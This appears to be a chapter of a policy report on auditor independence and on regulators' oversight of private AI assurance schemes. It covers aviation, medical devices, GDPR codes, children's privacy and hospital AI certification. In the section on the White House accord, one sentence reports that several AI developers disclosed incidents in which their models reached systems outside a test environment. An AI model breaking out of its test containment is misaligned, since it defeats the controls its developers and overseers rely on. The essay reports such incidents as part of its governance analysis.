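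This produced different results in different countries. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that before the 2017 judgment, German courts had consistently rejected claims against TÜV, while a French commercial court had accepted them. In 2021 a French appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 to each successful claimant.

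The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but not the order to compensate. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the warning sign that court relied on dated from 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the matter, thirteen years after the fraud came to light. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), French rulings in 2024 again held that a certifier could be liable if it failed to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

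The ruling against TÜV concerned how vigilant it had been, not whether it had favoured a paying client. Independence alone would not have exposed PIP, because an assessor with no financial ties could still have announced its visits and trusted the paperwork. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers. An assessor of a hiring tool could look for discrepancies in the provider's records, for example by comparing the number of applicants in its bias test with the number in the tool's logs.

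### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, a manufacturer's own employees can do much of the official assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, authorises some Boeing staff to check designs on its behalf. These employees have a duty to the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

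The US House transport committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the agency. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. The report also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied perceived potential undue pressure.

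The FAA was also at fault. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had contributed to this, and admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Congress kept the system of delegation, but a law it passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in which employees could act on the agency's behalf and prohibited Boeing from interfering with their work. A regulator that let AI providers' staff certify their employers' models would need similar powers and enough experts of its own to notice when those staff left something out.

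### What the new American laws require

Under California's SB 813, an audit can be evidence in court but does not decide the case. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) that carry out the audits may charge the firms they assess reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the result, according to the text published by GovBuddy. IVOs must report changes in their funding every year, and the state can consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend them. These rules do not prevent a provider from rehiring an IVO because it was lenient last time.

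A second Californian law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that firms need to comply with state law on AI. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), includes several rules on independence:

- Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as one.
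- They may not assess a system or control that they designed or operated for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The second rule is narrower than a ban on consulting. A firm could advise a provider on its privacy policy and still audit its hiring tool, unless the advisory contract was large enough to impair the firm's independence.

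The last rule was stricter in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can now apply for a job with the client within days of finishing a favourable report.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The exemption also covers the requirement that an audit team have the necessary expertise. Accountants have long experience managing conflicts of interest, but many have never tested an AI model, so clients should ask who will do the technical work.

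Auditors must disclose what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public can report misconduct through the register, but may have little evidence of it if they have never seen an audit.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the responsible agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a specialist with five employees.

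Neither law obliges firms to have their AI audited. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from January 2028 requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, meaning companies with over $500 million in revenue that train the most powerful models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an article from the law firm Skadden, explains the details. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models and must report every way the developer failed to comply with the law. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

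Publishing audit reports makes lenient audits riskier, because outsiders can compare a report with what they know about the developer. Redactions will limit what they can compare, and the developer still hires its own auditor.

### Why the UK started with professional standards

The British government has concentrated on making AI auditing a profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market.

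The UK government considered certifying auditors but decided to work on professional standards first. An exam for auditors needs an agreed syllabus, and there isn't one yet for AI. The government planned to bring interested groups together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, which could later be the basis for certification or a register. In June 2026 it launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026).

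This order makes sense for making auditors competent but does less to make them independent. A code of ethics can tell auditors to refuse a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor who follows the code may still lose work to one who ignores it. The government can require auditors to be independent of their clients without waiting for a syllabus. It may hesitate because it also wants the market to grow, to as much as £18.8 billion by 2035.

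### Whether strict rules leave enough assessors

Critics of strict independence rules can argue that too few people know how to test advanced AI. Many of those who do have worked for the companies that build it. If a scheme excluded everyone with past ties to the industry, the remaining assessors might miss a serious fault. The FAA's experience with MCAS supports this concern, because the agency was separate from Boeing but didn't understand the software well enough to question it.

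The Gujarat reforms changed who chose and paid the auditors, without excluding anyone. In both years, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, probably because the pay was better. This is only partly reassuring for AI, since far more people can measure pollution in wastewater than can test a frontier model.

Rules can also restrict only particular ties between auditors and companies. AB 1405 lets a provider's former employee audit its competitors immediately, but requires a one-year wait before auditing the provider itself. A lifetime ban would exclude many more experts and add little protection.

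The supply of assessors may also grow as more firms have to hire them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that she expects more audits to become compulsory. People will be more willing to train as assessors if they can count on steady work at a reasonable fee.

The shortage of assessors is an especially unconvincing excuse for weak rules on hiring tools, because checking pass rates takes only basic statistics and access to the employer's records. A scheme owner could therefore assign assessors at random from a register and have others repeat a sample of the tests.

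Keeping auditors independent is harder for frontier models because only a few teams may be able to assess them, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The state could, for example, choose one team for three years and have another repeat some of its tests. Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. If legislators extended that charge to cover audits, developers would still pay for them but would no longer choose the auditor.

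## What the regulator must keep: recognition, monitoring and sanctions

An independent auditor can find that a warehouse company's screening tool rejects too many women, but neither the auditor nor the trade association behind the code can order the company to stop using the tool. Only a public authority can do that, and it also needs powers over any private scheme it relies on for some of its work.

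| Power | How a regulator could use it with the warehouse code |
|---|---|
| Approve the scheme | Refuse to recognise the code until it states what gap in pass rates starts an investigation |
| Demand data | Obtain the membership list, test results and records of discipline |
| Inspect members directly | Recalculate pass rates from a member's own records and compare them with the assessor's figures |
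| Hear complaints | Let a rejected applicant complain without going to the association first |
| Require amendments | Set a deadline for adding rules on AI agents that reject applicants themselves |
| Withdraw recognition | End the code's legal benefits if the association stops checking its members |
| Act against false claims | Penalise a company that still displays the badge after its expulsion |

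Data and inspections matter most in everyday supervision. Without them, the regulator depends on what the association chooses to report, and the association loses a membership fee whenever it expels a member.

Withdrawing recognition is a drastic step, because careful members also lose the benefits they paid for. As with the pyramid of penalties for companies, the regulator needs milder measures it can use sooner, such as a public warning, a deadline for improvements or a fine on the scheme owner.

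### Codes and certificates under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given public authorities most of these powers since May 2018. Under Article 40, an association can write a code on how firms in its sector should handle personal data. The national data protection authority must approve the code and any later amendment. If the code covers several member states, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, gives its opinion first. The European Commission can then declare the code valid throughout the EU.

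An accredited body monitors the private firms that sign up. Article 41 requires this body to be independent, to handle complaints, and to take action against members that break the code, such as suspending or excluding them. The body must tell the authority what it did and why. The authority can revoke the body's accreditation and, if the body fails to act, fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

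The authority or the EDPB approves the certification criteria. A certification body then examines the applicant, which must give it access to the relevant data processing. Article 42 limits certificates to three years and requires the certification body or the authority to withdraw a certificate if the holder no longer meets the criteria. The authority can also order a certification body not to issue a certificate.

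A certificate does not reduce the firm's legal responsibility. If a certified hospital leaks patients' records, the authority can investigate and fine it like any other hospital. It must consider the certificate when it sets the fine, as it must with a code.

The EDPB's public register, *Codes of conduct*, had 39 entries in August 2026. They cover at least 24 different codes, but some entries are rules for accrediting monitoring bodies, and one German code appears twice. The codes include ones for Polish hospitals, Italian credit-assessment systems and Italian employment agencies. Three are transnational, two for cloud computing and one for clinical research.

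The European Data Protection Board's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries, including at least nine separate schemes, three of which award a European seal. Six of the nine have general criteria, so a hospital and a recruitment firm could apply for the same certificate. Such criteria are unlikely to explain how either should test an AI model.

Neither register records sanctions. Monitoring bodies must report their disciplinary action to the authority, but the GDPR does not require them to publish it. An outsider can't tell from the registers whether members follow the codes or whether nobody checks. An AI scheme should publish how many members it inspected, suspended and excluded each year.

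The codes in the register also arrange their monitoring differently. The accounting firm KPMG monitors the Polish hospital code, while the Austrian internet providers' association and the clinical research federation use internal bodies. The GDPR allows internal monitoring if the body is independent enough, but the people who judge a member then work within an organisation that the member helps to fund. Public bodies do not need an accredited monitor. If an AI code for hospitals followed this model, only private hospitals would have one, although the data protection authority could still inspect public hospitals.

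Complaints can also fail because people don't know where to send them. The Italian authority accredited the monitoring body for the employment agencies' code in January 2024, but in August 2026 the register still described the body's website as under construction. The entry may be out of date, but a job applicant relying on it would not have known where to complain.

### The American safe harbour for children's privacy

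The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Industry groups can write their own guidelines and submit them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which asks for public comments and decides within 180 days whether to approve them. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule. Each programme must also review every member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines.

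A website that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. This gives the guidelines a stronger legal effect than a GDPR code, so a lax programme can do more damage. The FTC can still investigate a member that it suspects of breaking the guidelines.

TRUSTe, whose privacy seal proved a poor guide to safe websites, also ran a children's privacy programme approved by the FTC. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 yearly reviews and had let clients describe it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008. The FTC relied on the general ban on deceptive practices, which it could also have applied to a scheme it had never approved.

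The $200,000 settlement came to less than $200 for each missed review. TRUSTe also had to give the FTC more detail about its children's programme each year and keep records of it for ten years. The programme remained approved. In 2017 TRUSTe paid another $100,000 to settle a case with New York's attorney general, who had found its checks for tracking software on children's websites inadequate.

The FTC was stricter with another programme, Aristotle International, which it removed from its list of approved programmes in August 2021. FTC staff had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough, and Aristotle withdrew. Such a removal protects children only if the FTC then watches the former members, which may join another programme or none.

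Companies can also misuse a programme's name. In 2020 the FTC settled with Miniclip, a maker of online games that had kept claiming to belong to one programme for about four years after the programme ended its membership. Parents could not easily have discovered this, because programmes did not have to publish their members' names.

Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), published in April of that year, safe harbour programmes must now publish their membership lists and report their members and approved websites to the FTC. They had 90 days to publish the lists and six months to report to the FTC, according to Skadden's *FTC Finalizes Long-Awaited Child Online Privacy Rule Amendments* (2025). According to the FTC's supporting statement, *COPPA Final Rule* (2025), programmes must also update the public lists every six months and put more information in their annual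 reports. Every three years, they must describe the technology and methods they use to assess members.

These reports should help the FTC notice when a programme has little capacity to check websites. But the reports come from the programmes themselves, as TRUSTe's assurances did. The FTC would learn more by testing a few certified websites each year and comparing its results with the programme's.

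*Understanding new COPPA amendments*, by the approved programme PRIVO, welcomes the changes and warns that weak programmes undermine self-regulation. PRIVO has a commercial interest in the issue, because competitors with easier reviews can take its clients. A regulator can use that interest by inviting programmes to report one another's failures.

### When breaking a code pays

Suppose following the warehouse code costs a company $200,000 a year. If the company skips the tests, the worst the association can do is expel it, which would lose it $500,000 in business. With a 5% chance of detection each year, the expected penalty is 0.05 × $500,000, or $25,000, which is one-eighth of what the company saves.

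A regulator could inspect members without notice and fine offenders. If this raised the chance of detection to 20% and the penalty to $2 million, the expected penalty would be $400,000.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain or loss from breaking the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Expulsion, worth $500,000 | $25,000 | Gains $175,000 |
| 20% | Expulsion, worth $500,000 | $100,000 | Gains $100,000 |
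| 5% | Fine of $2 million | $100,000 | Gains $100,000 |
| 20% | Fine of $2 million | $400,000 | Loses $200,000 |

Neither more inspections nor a bigger fine is enough alone in this example. With a $2 million fine, following the code is cheaper than breaking it only if the chance of detection exceeds 10%. If the chance stays at 5%, the fine has to exceed $4 million, which a small company might be unable to pay.

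When detection rates are low, companies also learn over time that they can profit from breaking the code. If the chance of detection is 5% a year, a company has a 77% chance of breaking the code for five years without being caught, saving $1 million. Its competitors may notice that it has lower costs and has not been punished.

This calculation leaves out reputation, insurance and buyers' demands, any of which could reverse the result. Suppose a retailer uses only warehouses that belong to the scheme, and the company earns $4 million a year in profit from that retailer. Losing that profit for one year would raise the cost of expulsion to $4.5 million. Even with a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $225,000, more than the company saves. Higher insurance premiums for expelled companies could increase the penalty further.

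But buyers and insurers can react only if they learn about the expulsion, so the association has to publish it. Buyers and insurers also have different interests from job applicants. A retailer might insist on the certificate to avoid bad publicity, and be satisfied with it even if the underlying tests are poor. The regulator therefore can't assume that commercial pressure will replace fines.

### The White House accord

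The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for all AI, has no statute behind it. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls for its most advanced models:

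- Internal controls to monitor what models can do, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors.

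The auditor checks the company against what the company itself intended, so a company could set undemanding controls and pass, just as a provider can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while setting itself a lenient limit. The audit reports go to the board's committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish them or send them to the government.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In the weeks before, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment, so the companies were promising to control a problem that had already occurred.

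On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. By the end of December, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

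*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may sign contracts before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force adopted a charter in October. The task force also agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies, but the accord gives it no power to inspect a company, demand an audit report or fine anyone for missing a deadline. If a company falsely told its customers that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could probably treat the claim as deceptive, but a company that openly abandoned the accord would be harder to pursue.

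*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. That prospect could put pressure on them only if they expect the government to act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, already treated it as a success. The president has also told firms to police themselves, so signatories have little reason to fear a federal law soon. The audits that Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028 are a more definite threat, because they come with publication and fines.

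The accord could still be useful in the meantime. Companies that build internal teams and find auditors now will be better prepared for a legal duty later. Legislators will also be able to see which commitments were practical, but only if the companies share what their auditors found.

### Whether oversight makes schemes too slow

Industry can object that public approval removes the speed that made a private scheme attractive. The GDPR offers some support for this. Yaros, Hadnes Bruder and colleagues discuss two codes for cloud providers in *EDPB adopts opinions on first transnational Codes of Conduct*. The French authority did not accredit the first monitoring body for one of them until June 2021, three years after the GDPR began to apply. But part of that time was spent on drafting, so the authorities were not responsible for the whole delay. The White House accord had a set of deadlines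 about two months after it was signed, but nobody outside the companies had to approve their controls.

Even when a private programme needs the regulator's approval to change its guidelines, it can move faster than the public rule it supports. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, by BBB National Programs, which runs one of the approved children's programmes, dates the start of the FTC's latest rule revision to 2019, six years before the final rule. A programme that wanted stricter guidelines could have proposed them to the FTC without waiting for the revision.

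Most of the regulator's powers do not delay a new rule, because inspections, complaints and action against false claims happen after a code is in use. Only approval has to come first, and the regulator can limit it to the parts that affect people's rights. For the warehouse code, it could approve only the groups to compare, the measure and the threshold. The association could then introduce a better test for career-gap bias immediately and send the regulator a copy, but it would have to wait for permission to tolerate a larger gap in pass rates.

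A regulator could also treat changes to a code as approved unless it objects within, say, 30 days. This works for changes that strengthen the code or correct technical errors, but it is risky for changes that weaken a protection, because an understaffed regulator could let them through unread.

The regulator can usually tell whether the association's checks can be trusted by inspecting a random sample of members. This limits the cost of inspections, which is a better objection to them than delay. If the regulator had to inspect every member, it might as well enforce the law directly and do without the scheme. Suppose the code has 200 members and the association's assessors have missed serious faults at 20 of them. If the regulator inspects 20 members at random, it has nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one of those faults. It can then examine how the association works and inspect more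 members if necessary.

Even 20 inspections a year require staff who can read a hiring tool's logs and recalculate its pass rates. A regulator without such staff should not give the code any legal effect that depends on the association doing its job, such as a presumption that members comply with the law. It could still recommend the code as guidance.

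## Hospitals: voluntary certification of AI use

American hospitals can apply for a certificate showing that they use AI responsibly. The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that inspects and accredits hospitals, launched the certificate on 1 June 2026 after working for a year with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Hospitals already have legal duties on safety, discrimination and privacy, and the certificate helps with some of these far more than with others.

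### From partnership to certificate

When the partnership began in June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced that it would issue AI guidance for more than 80% of the country's health care organisations and programmes. That figure includes all those it could advise, whether or not they had agreed to follow the guidance.

The two organisations published their guidance on 17 September 2025 and planned to release a playbook by the end of the year, according to AHA News' *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). CHAI released a set of playbooks in the last week of May 2026, several months late.

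*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, gives general advice on seven subjects. For example, it advises hospitals to put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. The playbooks add suggested controls and examples on eight topics, including risk assessments and supplier management. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 health care organisations helped to develop them.

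A hospital can use the playbooks to prepare for certification, which covers five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring safety and effectiveness; and transparency, education and training. The guidance also recommends reporting AI safety incidents confidentially to an independent body. Such reporting is not one of the five areas, but reviewers may ask about it when they assess monitoring.

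The programme does not certify AI products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) adds that the programme does not judge whether a hospital has chosen appropriate uses for AI. A certified hospital could therefore use a poor sepsis model, or use a good one on patients it was not meant for.

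### How a review works

Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first to earn the certificate in July 2026. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). Using "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections, the reviewer picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the supplier's contract, the network's risk assessment and the data it had used to evaluate the tool. The reviewer then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. An emergency nurse explained that she and her colleagues treated its output as one more piece of information, like a blood test.

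A tracer can expose a policy that exists only on paper, such as a requirement to question the sepsis model's alerts that the nurses have never heard of. But the reviewer picks from the hospital's own list, so the tracer will miss any tool that isn't on it. Hospitals also have some freedom to decide what to list. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that each organisation can decide whether the AI in its laundry's washing machines needs oversight. That is sensible for washing machines, but a reviewer should compare the list with purchasing records in case a hospital has left out something important.

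The Joint Commission's general accreditation fees depend on a hospital's services and its average daily number of patients. Hospitals pay a fee every year of a three-year cycle and another in the year the Joint Commission visits, according to its website. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor Healthcare Innovation gave a price or an expiry date for the AI certificate when they reported its launch. The expiry date matters to patients because a hospital may replace many of its tools within a few years.

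Hackensack Meridian Health told the public that the certificate recognised it as "a national leader" in responsible AI. Its announcement accurately listed the areas the Joint Commission reviewed, but did not mention that the certificate does not cover individual AI tools.

### What the certificate adds to the law

| Law | Who has the main duty | How certification can help | What it does not settle |
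|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | The product's maker | The hospital tracks updates and reports faults to the maker | Whether the product is safe and effective enough to sell |
| Section 1557 ban on discrimination | The hospital | The hospital has records of its checks for bias | Whether those checks were reasonable efforts |
| HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | The hospital, and contractors that handle patient data for it | The hospital has access controls, contracts and a plan for data breaches | Whether a particular use of patient data was lawful |

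The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices mainly by placing duties on their makers, and it reviews many devices before they are sold. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. The rules for generative AI are still unsettled. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on possible frameworks (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

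Certification may be most useful after a hospital starts using a device. Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* described monitoring devices at that stage as a problem the FDA had not solved. A sepsis model that worked well in the maker's tests may miss more cases in a hospital with older patients. The maker may never find out unless the hospital compares the model's alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Certified hospitals are supposed to have a process for doing this.

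The certificate gives hospitals less help than they need on discrimination. Section 1557 requires reasonable efforts against bias in decision tools. The guidance advises hospitals to ask the supplier which groups of patients it tested the tool on, then to check the tool on their own patients before and after introducing it. This advice is sound but leaves open the same questions as the regulator's letter, such as how many patients to test the tool on. Section 1557 gives certificate holders no presumption of compliance.

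Hospitals may also find it harder to get information from suppliers. The federal certification programme for health record software requires "model cards", which describe how an AI tool works and how its developer tested it. In February 2026 the California Attorney General (2026) opposed a federal proposal to drop this requirement. CHAI has its own model card, and the guidance recommends that hospitals ask for one. Without a federal requirement, a small hospital would have little power to make a supplier provide it.

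On privacy, the guidance partly repeats what the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already requires, such as disclosing no more patient data than necessary. It also covers data that HIPAA does not protect. Once a hospital has properly removed names and other identifying details, HIPAA's restrictions no longer apply, so a supplier could use the data to train a commercial product. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to limit such uses by contract, forbid suppliers from re-identifying patients, and keep the right to audit the suppliers.

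### Deemed status and the evidence on accreditation

The Joint Commission's older work accrediting hospitals shows how a private scheme can become almost compulsory. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can either have a state agency inspect it or get accreditation from an approved private body. Medicare treats an accredited hospital as meeting the conditions, which is known as deemed status. The Joint Commission has had this role since Congress amended the Social Security Act in 1965, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accreditation options update*.

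The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, supervises the accreditors. Their requirements must be at least as strict as Medicare's, and they must apply for renewed approval at least every six years, as CMS explained in an earlier notice on the Joint Commission. CMS's 2025 review of the Joint Commission also covered its conflict-of-interest rules and its agreement to hand over inspection reports (Federal Register, 2025).

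CMS used to have less control, because the 1965 law guaranteed the Joint Commission's role and CMS could not withdraw it. In 2004 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed state agencies' repeat inspections of 500 accredited hospitals. The agencies found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed such problems at 123. The Joint Commission has since changed its methods, partly by adopting tracers, and Congress ended its guaranteed status in a 2008 law.

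Research on patients gives only weak evidence that accreditation improves care. *Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. Among Medicare patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Readmission rates were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, but death rates after surgery were the same. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by another private body. Every hospital in the study was inspected in some way, so the results can't show whether inspection is better than none.

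*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during Joint Commission inspections with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Thirty-day mortality was 7.03% for patients admitted during inspections and 7.21% for the others. Staff may have been more careful while inspectors were present, but the improvement did not last. For AI tools, reviewers could avoid this problem by examining a whole year of logs.

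The AI certificate does not affect Medicare payments, and hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation can apply for it. Hospitals may still come to feel they need it, because insurers could ask for it and an injured patient's lawyer could argue that a careful hospital would have followed the guidance. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, calls the guidance non-binding but advises hospitals to consider following the emerging industry consensus.

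The Joint Commission could also add AI requirements to its general accreditation, but it has recently been cutting requirements. It removed 48% of those for hospitals from January 2026, according to its newsletter (Joint Commission, 2025). In slides for Ohio hospitals, the Joint Commission (2025) reported reducing the number that went beyond Medicare's rules from 348 to 197, because the removed ones were redundant, obsolete, of limited benefit or not based on evidence. New AI requirements would also go beyond Medicare's rules, so the Joint Commission should have evidence that they help patients before making them a condition of accreditation.

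If Congress or CMS wanted deemed status to cover AI, CMS would first need its own AI requirements. Otherwise it would have nothing to compare the Joint Commission's criteria with, and a private body would in effect be setting the conditions for hospitals to receive public money.

### The dispute over CHAI

CHAI's backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. Two senior officials from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) joined its board as non-voting members under President Biden, and Republican lawmakers criticised the government's involvement. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI scrapped the laboratories it had planned for testing AI products.

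In October 2025 the Trump administration publicly rejected the coalition. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, warned that it could become a "cartel" that start-ups would have to join to compete, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Gizmodo reported that he objected to companies having to submit their products to competitors for analysis. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, O'Neill and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised their article and called for the government to stop CHAI from building a "regulatory cartel", in a post quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

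CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that its 3,000 members include start-ups and smaller health care providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). Any organisation can join, which answers the complaint about exclusion but not the one about influence, because a start-up with five employees can't attend as many meetings as Microsoft.

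The officials overstated CHAI's legal position. O'Neill and Makary wrote that the Biden administration had given it power to regulate, yet O'Neill told Politico that it had no regulatory authority. Their concern about competition was more justified when CHAI still planned to test products. The Joint Commission's certificate is for hospitals, so a start-up doesn't have to show its model to a rival. But certified hospitals will want test results and model cards from their suppliers, and large companies can provide these more easily than start-ups.

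A code can also be too gentle. The guidance defends voluntary incident reporting partly on the grounds that it avoids a "stifling regulatory burden". But INPO's confidential reviews of nuclear plants were backed by a regulator, and a hospital that keeps using a dangerous sepsis model needs to face a similar threat of regulatory action. HHS could provide that threat by enforcing Section 1557 and device law, whatever it thinks of CHAI.

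### Small hospitals

The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the federal government, wrote to HHS that small health care businesses are adopting AI but still face significant barriers. A certificate that required a large committee of specialists would add another barrier.

The Joint Commission asked hospitals how much work its draft criteria would involve and changed them in response. It had considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but dropped the idea. Walders told Healthcare Dive that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. Ken Grubbs, who runs the Joint Commission's certification operations, said hospitals could choose the approach that worked for them as long as they followed the safety principles.

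This flexibility makes the certificate cheaper to earn but harder to interpret, because two certified hospitals may have done very different amounts of testing. The criteria could allow flexibility on committees but set strict rules on results, such as requiring every hospital to count the sepsis cases its model missed. A hospital with 30 cases a year could not learn much from its own count, so it should be able to pool its figures with other hospitals that use the same version of the model.

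The guidance also allows hospitals to rely on suppliers for monitoring. Small hospitals will be the most likely to do so, which leaves suppliers checking their own products. Pooled figures would give these hospitals another source of information.

### URAC and the radiologists

The Joint Commission has competitors. URAC, which accredits pharmacies, insurers and other health care organisations, launched its AI accreditation on 15 September 2025. The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced a third scheme in December 2026, according to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

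| | Joint Commission | URAC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations that use AI in health care | Users and developers of health care AI | Radiology facilities |
| What reviewers examine | Governance, data, bias, monitoring and training | Risk management and monitoring, plus testing and disclosure by developers | Governance, deployment and monitoring |
| Progress | First certificate in July 2026 | First three accreditations announced in August 2026 | Ten pilot sites in 2027 |

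URAC's separate track for developers is its main advantage. Developers must explain how they test a model before release, deal with declining performance and tell customers about its limits. A hospital can't discover most of this for itself. But URAC, too, accredits organisations rather than products.

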